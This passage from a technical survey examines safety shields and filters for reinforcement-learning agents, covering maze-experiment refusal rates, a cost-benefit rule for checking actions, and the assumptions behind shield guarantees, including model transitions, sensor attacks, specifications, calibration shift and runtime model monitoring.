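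| World model's own latent | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 16% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The goal and stopping rates cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact rates cover all 150 runs. A run counts as stopped if the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. In the planner runs, the separate encoder used a different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe recorded actions instead of 16%.

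The filter with the lowest overlap blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. Using 200 latent groups instead of 100 lowered the overlap to about 0.85 for the world model's own latent and 0.37 for the separate encoder, but did not change the ranking.

When the filter refused 30% of safe actions, 61% of runs stopped, probably because the planner kept proposing similar actions in the same place and the filter kept refusing them. If each refusal were independent, the ball would need about 1.4 attempts per safe action on average, which would add only a little time.

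With the separate encoder, 6% of runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% with the world model's own latent. But the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 3% for the filter on the separate encoder, even though both accepted about 2% of hazards overall.

The separate encoder's advantage depends on the calibration level, which is the share of hazards the filter may accept. At 0.2%, the filter refused 67% of safe actions when it used the world model's own latent and 28% when it used the separate encoder. At 20%, it refused about 4% with either one.

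The experiment covers one environment and one world model. The refusal rates apply to random recorded actions, whereas a planner proposes a different mix. Classifier quality also affected the results. Even a filter that received the full state, including the position of the block, refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

### Stuck runs, lost reward and lost information

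The ball could always brake, so the filters never left it without an action, but many of the belief-based shields in the TaxiNet and Obstacle tests did block every action. How serious this is depends on what the system can do next. It is a bigger problem for an aircraft in flight than for a warehouse robot, which can stand still and call for help.

Even when the agent always has an allowed action, it may lose much of its reward. In a grasping task, the vision-based filter of Tabbara and colleagues reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced the success rate from 100% to 40%. The controller followed a fixed plan and kept trying to move past the obstacle, so the arm often jittered in front of it. The shielded planners described earlier avoided some such losses by accounting for the shield during search.

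A shield can block actions that would give the agent useful information, a problem particular to agents that cannot see the true state. Suppose an agent is about to play 20 rounds of the two-door problem and can first move its microphone closer to the doors. The move has a 6% chance of releasing the hazard, but afterwards every sound is certain to be correct. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the move, then allows the agent to open a door in each round at a belief of 0.970. Over the 20 rounds, this gives a 46% chance of at least one wrong opening, far more than the 6% risk of moving the microphone. The agent also needs about 34 more sounds in total than it would after the move. This happens because the shield scores each action only by its immediate risk, not by how the information gained would make later actions safer.

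Blocking actions also limits what the designer can learn. If the filter blocks an action and the robot brakes instead, the designer cannot tell from the log whether the action would have been safe, and needs a simulator or a supervised test to find out.

### When checking pays

A simple calculation can weigh these costs against the harm that a filter prevents. Let $p$ be the share of proposed actions that are hazards, $m$ the share of hazards that the filter accepts, and $r$ the share of safe actions that it refuses. Let $H$ be the cost of one harm, $G$ the value lost by refusing a safe action, and $c$ the cost of one check. On average, checking pays when

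$$p(1-m)H > c + (1-p)\,r\,G.$$

The left side is the harm prevented per proposed action, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the value of the safe actions refused. If the check is free, the condition becomes

$$\frac{H}{G} > \frac{(1-p)\,r}{p\,(1-m)}.$$

In the maze experiment, the right side of the rule is $(0.832 \times 0.161)/(0.168 \times 0.979)$, or about 0.8, for the separate encoder, and $(0.832 \times 0.302)/(0.168 \times 0.982)$, or about 1.5, for the world model's own latent. If the harm from hitting an obstacle equals the value of a safe action, the first filter is worth using and the second is not.

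This is an illustration, not an estimate for a real robot. It assumes that:

- without the filter, the agent would carry out every proposed action;
- the proposed actions resemble the random ones in the recorded data;
- every harm has the same cost, and every refused safe action loses the same value;
- refusing a hazard loses nothing, and the fallback is harmless;
- one refusal does not make another more likely.

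The planner runs probably violate the last assumption, so we count their results directly. Compared with no filter, the filter on the world model's own latent prevented about 66 contacts in the 150 runs but reduced the number of goals reached by about 36. It was therefore worth using if avoiding a contact mattered more than about 0.55 times as much as reaching a goal. The filter on the separate encoder prevented about 62 contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, so it was worth using however little harm a contact did, as long as the check itself had no other downside.

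Hazards are much rarer in most practical systems than among random pushes in a maze. If only 1 proposed action in 1,000 were a hazard and the other rates stayed the same, avoiding a harm would have to be worth about 160 times as much as a safe action to justify using the better filter, and about 310 times as much to justify the worse one. The overhead of checking also matters more when hazards are rare. An overhead per check of 1% of the value of a safe action raises the break-even point by only 0.06 in the maze, but by about 10 if 1 action in 1,000 is a hazard.

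A designer can use the same calculation to choose how strict to make a filter. With the separate encoder, lowering the share of hazards accepted from 2% to 0.2% raises the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28%. At the maze's hazard rate, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if preventing a harm is worth more than about 33 safe actions. With the world model's own latent, preventing a harm would have to be worth about 100 safe actions.

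## What must be true for a shield's guarantee to hold

A shield can let an agent cause harm even when the shield's safety proof is correct, because every such proof depends on assumptions about the environment, the sensors and the software. The main assumptions are that the model contains every transition that can occur, that the state estimate never rules out the true state, that the specification covers the harm that matters, that the calibration data resemble what the agent later encounters, and that the code does what the proof describes.

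### The model contains every transition

In the version of the two-door problem with warning lamps, a flash above a door proves that the hazard is behind it. After a flash on the left, a strict shield rules out every state but one and allows the right-hand door. If the hazard can occasionally move to the other door, even as a door opens, and the designer left this transition out of the model, the shield will sometimes let the agent open a door onto the hazard, even though every step of its calculation is correct.

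Carr and colleagues work out how far a model may differ from the real environment. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat T$ those in the model. If the specification only forbids harmful states, the shield remains valid as long as

$$T(s,a,s') > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \hat T(s,a,s') > 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a, s'.$$

The model must include every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. (Carr and colleagues once reverse this condition when introducing the theorem, but their definition and the theorem itself state it as given here.) For a reach-avoid specification, the model must include exactly the transitions that can happen.

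An extra transition in the model can only add possible states, which makes the shield stricter. If the designer wrongly believed that the hazard could cross over, the shield would block both doors forever, which is safe but useless. An extra transition can do more damage when the agent must also reach a goal. The robot at the sticking gate in the first section eventually gets through because each push has some chance of success. If someone has welded the gate shut, the model contains a route that does not exist. The shield may then let the robot enter a corridor with no other way out to the goal, where it will stay safe but keep pushing the gate without ever reaching the goal.

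Nobody can list everything that may happen on a street, so designers usually exaggerate what the environment can do. In the driving tests of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the model overestimated how fast cars accelerate and underestimated how well they brake. This margin covers only what the designer thought of. Their model lets a pedestrian move 1 metre per half-second, or 2 metres per second, so a child running at 4 metres per second makes a transition that the model lacks. A higher limit would cover the child, but the car would have to brake earlier for every pedestrian.

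Rounding can also lose transitions. The same driving model places cars on a grid with 2-metre spacing, but a car at 1 metre per second moves only half a metre per time step. A model that rounded each new position to the nearest grid point would never move this car. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that discretisation errors occasionally left their pedestrian shield with no allowed action, although no test violated the specification. Scarbro and Mangal limit their guarantee to the finite model for this reason. Their TaxiNet model has only five sideways positions and three headings, so a guarantee for a real aircraft would also need a bound on the error from this simplification.

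### Learning the transitions from data

If no expert can write the model, the designer can estimate it from samples. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this before the agent starts to learn. They try every action in every state of a simulator, count the outcomes, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability, as Scarbro and Mangal do for sensor errors. These intervals define a robust MDP, which gives each action in each state a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one.

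The shield then extends the method of declaring risk in advance. With risk level $q$ in the current state, an agent that chooses action $a$ without randomising declares a level $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state, and the shield requires

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

Each declared level must also be at least $V(s')$, an upper bound on the risk the agent would face from $s'$ if it acted as safely as possible and the probabilities were as bad as the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the total risk within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best shielded policy comes close to the best safe policy as the intervals narrow. This result needs an extra condition, which always holds if the shield works with the full state.

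Counts alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know in advance either which transitions exist or the smallest probability $p_{\min}$ that any existing transition can have. To rule out unseen outcomes using $p_{\min}$, the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes must add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, leaving less than $p_{\min}$ for any other outcome. If an action always gives the same result, a 95% interval meets this condition after 368 samples for $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and after 3,688 for $p_{\min} = 0.001$. A shield that needs many intervals to be correct at once requires more samples.

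The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. A shield that used the raw estimated probabilities often missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes, though it frequently earned good rewards. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. As sample sizes grew large, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that had the true model. Each measured safety rate came from 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to detect rare violations, so the proof is the main evidence for the method.

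This work assumes full observation. The shield reads the state, or a simplified version of it, at every step, and the samples must record the true state before and after each action. Scarbro and Mangal assume the opposite, exact dynamics and uncertain sensors. A designer who is unsure of both the dynamics and the sensors cannot rely on either guarantee as it stands.

### The state estimate never rules out the true state

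The theorems of Carr and colleagues still hold when the model's transition probabilities are wrong, but they assume that it has the right observations for each state. If the left lamp flashes by mistake while the hazard is on the right, a strict shield removes the true state from the support and allows the right-hand door. If the hazard cannot move, no later observation restores that state. If the right lamp then flashes too, the support becomes empty. An empty support proves that the model or a sensor is wrong, so a sensible program would stop the agent. Particle filters that miss rare states and encoders that discard safety information violate the same assumption, even when every sensor works.

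Late readings cause a similar problem. The delay-tolerant shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues cover delays only up to an assumed maximum. If that maximum is three steps, the shield checks positions up to 3 metres from where the pedestrian was last observed. If a network fault delays the reading by five steps, the pedestrian may be 5 metres away, outside the checked positions.

Tampering is harder to handle than random error because an attacker can choose the most harmful reading. A microphone that is wrong 15% of the time rarely makes the same mistake several times in a row, but an attacker can forge as many sounds as necessary. With a risk threshold of 0.95, two forged sounds are enough to make the shield open the hazardous door.

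Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, design a filter for an attacker who knows the system, its true state and the defence. The attacker controls up to $s$ of the $p$ sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. The state must change linearly, and the other sensors must be exact. If $X_i$ is the set of states that fit the whole record of sensor $i$, the plausible states are

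$$X = \bigcup_{\Gamma}\ \bigcap_{i \in \Gamma} X_i,$$

where $\Gamma$ runs over every group of $p-s$ sensors. Each group might be the honest one, so the filter keeps every state that some group supports.

Suppose that a drone measures its distance from a wall and that an attacker controls one sensor:

- With three sensors reading 2, 2 and 8 metres, only 2 metres is plausible, because no other value fits two sensors.
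- With two sensors reading 2 and 8 metres, both distances are plausible.
- With one sensor, every distance is plausible.

In general, the state is certain if it can still be worked out after removing any $2s$ sensors. If it can be worked out after removing any $s$ sensors, but not any $2s$, a finite number of candidate states may remain. Otherwise, some attacks leave infinitely many candidates.

The filter then searches for a control input that satisfies the barrier condition in every plausible state. A drone that may be 2 or 8 metres from the wall can satisfy it by flying slowly enough to be safe at 2 metres. But if an aircraft would have to turn left in one plausible state and right in the other, no single input satisfies the condition in both, which is the common policy issue again.

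Tan and colleagues also prove that safety may be achievable when the full state stays ambiguous. The designer needs a suitable barrier function, enough sensors to keep the number of candidate states finite, and a set of sensors in which any $p-2s$ determine the quantities that matter for safety. For example, suppose a drone with a height limit has three altimeters and two satellite receivers that report only its horizontal position. An attacker who controls one receiver can leave two plausible horizontal positions. But any three of the five sensors include an altimeter, so the height is certain and the filter can enforce the limit, provided that horizontal position does not affect height. The guarantee starts only after the system has collected as many readings as the state has dimensions.

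The obvious weak point is the assumed limit on how many sensors are compromised. An attacker who can spoof one satellite receiver can probably spoof two of the same kind. Using sensors that work on different principles makes the limit more plausible, but no calculation inside the filter can confirm it.

Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) allows for bounded noise in the honest sensors. In tests, its filter kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack. Computation is also difficult, because 20 sensors with up to 5 compromised already form 15,504 groups. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents a method for linear systems that needs less computation.

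Another defence treats alerts from attack detectors as evidence. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) combines Bayesian inference on these alerts with active learning to recover the state estimate. On a pole-balancing task with extra sensors, the method substantially outperformed earlier estimators, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. It does not yet learn during operation how often its detectors miss an attack, and it has not yet been tested on real vehicles.

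### The specification names the harm that matters

A shield prevents only what its specification forbids. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) notes that most work writes safety requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The algorithm that turns the formula into a shield cannot check whether the formula expresses what the designer wanted.

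The pedestrian shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues counts a state as unsafe only if three conditions all hold: the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second, it is less than 5 metres from the pedestrian, and the pedestrian is closer to the crossing than the car. A car that hits a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second therefore satisfies the specification. For two cars approaching an intersection, they define a collision as both cars being the same distance from the crossing. Read literally, this formula forbids both cars from being 50 metres from the crossing, yet permits one to be in the middle of it while the other is 2 metres away. The shield avoided collisions in all their tests, but the proof guarantees only that the specification is met, which does not rule out every collision.

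Hamel-De le Court and colleagues restrict their shield to safety formulas, which an agent can violate only through some finite sequence of events. Some harms cannot be written as such formulas. "The ambulance never hits anyone" is a safety formula, but "the ambulance eventually arrives" is not, because the ambulance could still arrive after any finite wait. A designer who wants the shield to prevent long delays must set a deadline, and arriving a second late then violates the formula just as never arriving does.

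A faulty specification is arguably no reason to reject shields, since a reward function can also leave out a harm. A short formula, like the collision formula above, at least gives reviewers something specific to criticise. They can also search a simulator for runs that satisfy the formula but look dangerous. Neither method will find a harm that no reviewer has thought of and that the simulator does not represent.

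### The calibration data resemble deployment

If a shield uses a separate sensor error rate for each state, a new policy that changes which states the agent visits does not undermine its guarantee. The remaining danger is a change in how the sensor behaves in a given state, which Scarbro and Mangal call deployment shift. Such a change can push the error rates outside their intervals.

Suppose that the designer tested the two-door microphone in dry weather and put its accuracy between 0.75 and 0.90. Rain lowers it to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.95, the envelope shield still allows the right-hand door after three sounds from the left. The true probability that this door is safe is

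$$\frac{0.65^3}{0.65^3 + 0.35^3} \approx 0.865,$$

so the risk is 13.5% instead of the permitted 5%. More tests in dry weather would narrow the interval and make the mistake worse.

The same applies to models learned in a simulator. The intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues contain the simulator's transition probabilities with high confidence. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, more samples narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities. A designer can collect data under varied conditions and with the shield switched on, but conditions can still change afterwards, so some systems check the model while the agent is running.

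### The running code matches the proof

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute whether, or with what probability, a model meets a requirement. The result applies only to the model file, but a working shield also depends on other software. Carr and colleagues connected the model, the shield and the state estimator through Storm, wrote their own link to the reinforcement learning library TF-Agents, and used that library's masking function to block actions. If the shield listed the actions as north, south, east while the agent's network used north, east, south, the mask would block the wrong moves, and a proof about the winning region would not reveal the error.

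Running an agent that picks allowed actions at random is an easy way to find such errors, because a strict shield should never let that agent cause a violation. This test is unlikely to catch a mistake that affects only rare situations.

Designers can reduce their reliance on complicated solvers by checking the result separately. The robust shield, for example, does not need exact values of the lowest achievable risk. It is enough that $V$ equals 1 in every unsafe state and satisfies

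$$\min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s') \le V(s)$$

in every other state. A short independent program can test this inequality once per state. If it holds, a bug in the program that produced $V$ does not matter. The checker must still handle rounding correctly, and someone must still verify the code that applies the shield.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), link the proof even more closely to the running program. They describe a controller and its physics in a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and prove safety in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The ModelPlex tool then derives two run-time tests from the proven model, each with a proof of correctness. The controller monitor tests whether the model permits an action, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed change of state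 agrees with the model.

In their example, a car either accelerates at a fixed rate $A$ or coasts. If it accelerates for $t$ seconds from speed $v$, the model monitor requires the new speed to be $v + At$ and the distance travelled to be $vt + At^2/2$. With $A = 2$ m/s², $v = 10$ m/s and $t = 0.5$ s, the car should reach 11 m/s and travel 5.25 m. If its speed is only 8 m/s, the monitor reports that the model has failed.

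After such a failure, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the agent take any action until the observations fit the model again, which removes the restrictions when the situation is least predictable. They argue that a wrong model is not a sound basis for forbidding actions, and that returning to familiar conditions may require an action the model rules out. They reward the agent for returning to states that fit the model, and this reduced the number of unsafe states in what they call preliminary experiments. They claim no safety guarantee for this phase. A designer with a reliable fallback, such as braking, could use that instead.

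Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state. With noisy sensors, the exact equations in the example would fail at almost every step. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the approach to uncertainty about the model. The agent starts with several feasible models and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. This set of models plays the same role as a belief support, and the guarantee likewise holds only if the set contains the accurate model.

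### Testing the model while the agent runs

A single surprising outcome does not refute a stochastic model, so the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) accumulates evidence by betting against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Each bet is fair, meaning that its expected payoff per unit staked is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the model is right, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the run.

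In their example, an agent moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.65 to 0.85 and otherwise takes the agent left. A bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a failure is fair, because its expected payoff is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. If an unmodelled wind raises the true success rate to 0.95, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm comes after about 67 steps.

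A real monitor has to learn which bets work. In a version where the agent usually tries to move left, the best monitor built with knowledge of the wind needed about 130 steps to detect it. A monitor that used the agent's coordinates needed 350, one that scored only how likely each outcome was needed 1,200, and one that learned about each cell separately needed 2,100. A monitor that scores only likelihood can miss the wind entirely if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the wind then helps as many moves as it hinders and the errors cancel out.

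Kurečka and colleagues tested monitors on 835 cases with altered models, in runs of up to 10,000 steps. Of the runs in which a reference monitor with the true probabilities raised an alarm, their new general-purpose monitor missed 5%, the scoring monitor 16% and the cell-by-cell monitor 22%. When the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Checking took at most 6.5 milliseconds per step on average.

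The theory also covers POMDPs, where the monitor tests predictions about observations. In the two-door problem with the rain-affected microphone, the monitor could compare the first two sounds of each round. If the microphone's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.90, these sounds agree with probability 0.625 to 0.82, whereas in the rain they agree with probability 0.545. Even with the best possible bets on this comparison, the alarm would take about 225 rounds to go off. By then, the agent would have opened the wrong door nearly ten times, counting only rounds that began with three agreeing sounds.

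This kind of monitor is therefore better at finding persistent errors across many runs than at preventing the next accident. It raises an alarm immediately if an observation is impossible under the model, but the first such observation may be the accident itself. A hidden transition, such as the hazard crossing over behind the doors, may never produce an impossible observation. An attacker who knows the model can send readings that fit it. Testing the model's predictions also cannot reveal that the specification left out a harm.

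### Which guarantee needs which premise

A shield's guarantee holds only if the specification covers the relevant harm and the code matches the proof. The table lists the other premises. "Certain" includes events with probability 0 or 1, "probabilistic" means the risk is limited under known probabilities, and "statistical" means the guarantee also depends on a sample of data.

| Guarantee | Transitions | State estimate | Data |
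|---|---|---|---|
| Certain: no forbidden state | The model misses none; extra ones are harmless | The support always contains the true state | None |
| Certain: no forbidden state, and the goal with probability 1 | The model has exactly the right ones, and the agent keeps trying every allowed action | The support always contains the true state | None |
| Probabilistic: limit on total risk, by declaring risk in advance | The model has the right probabilities | The agent sees the state | None, if the probabilities are known |
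| Probabilistic: limit on the risk of each action, from a single belief | The model has the right probabilities | The sensor's error rates are exact | None, if the rates are known |
| Statistical: robust shield with learned transitions | The intervals contain the true probabilities, and the designer knows which transitions exist or their minimum probability | The agent sees the state | Samples come from the system in which the agent will act |
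| Statistical: belief envelope | The model has the right probabilities | The intervals contain the sensor's true error rates at every step | Labelled readings show how the sensor behaves in each state during use |
| Statistical: conformal sets of states | The perfect-perception shield has a correct model | The set contains the true state at the stated rate | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases |
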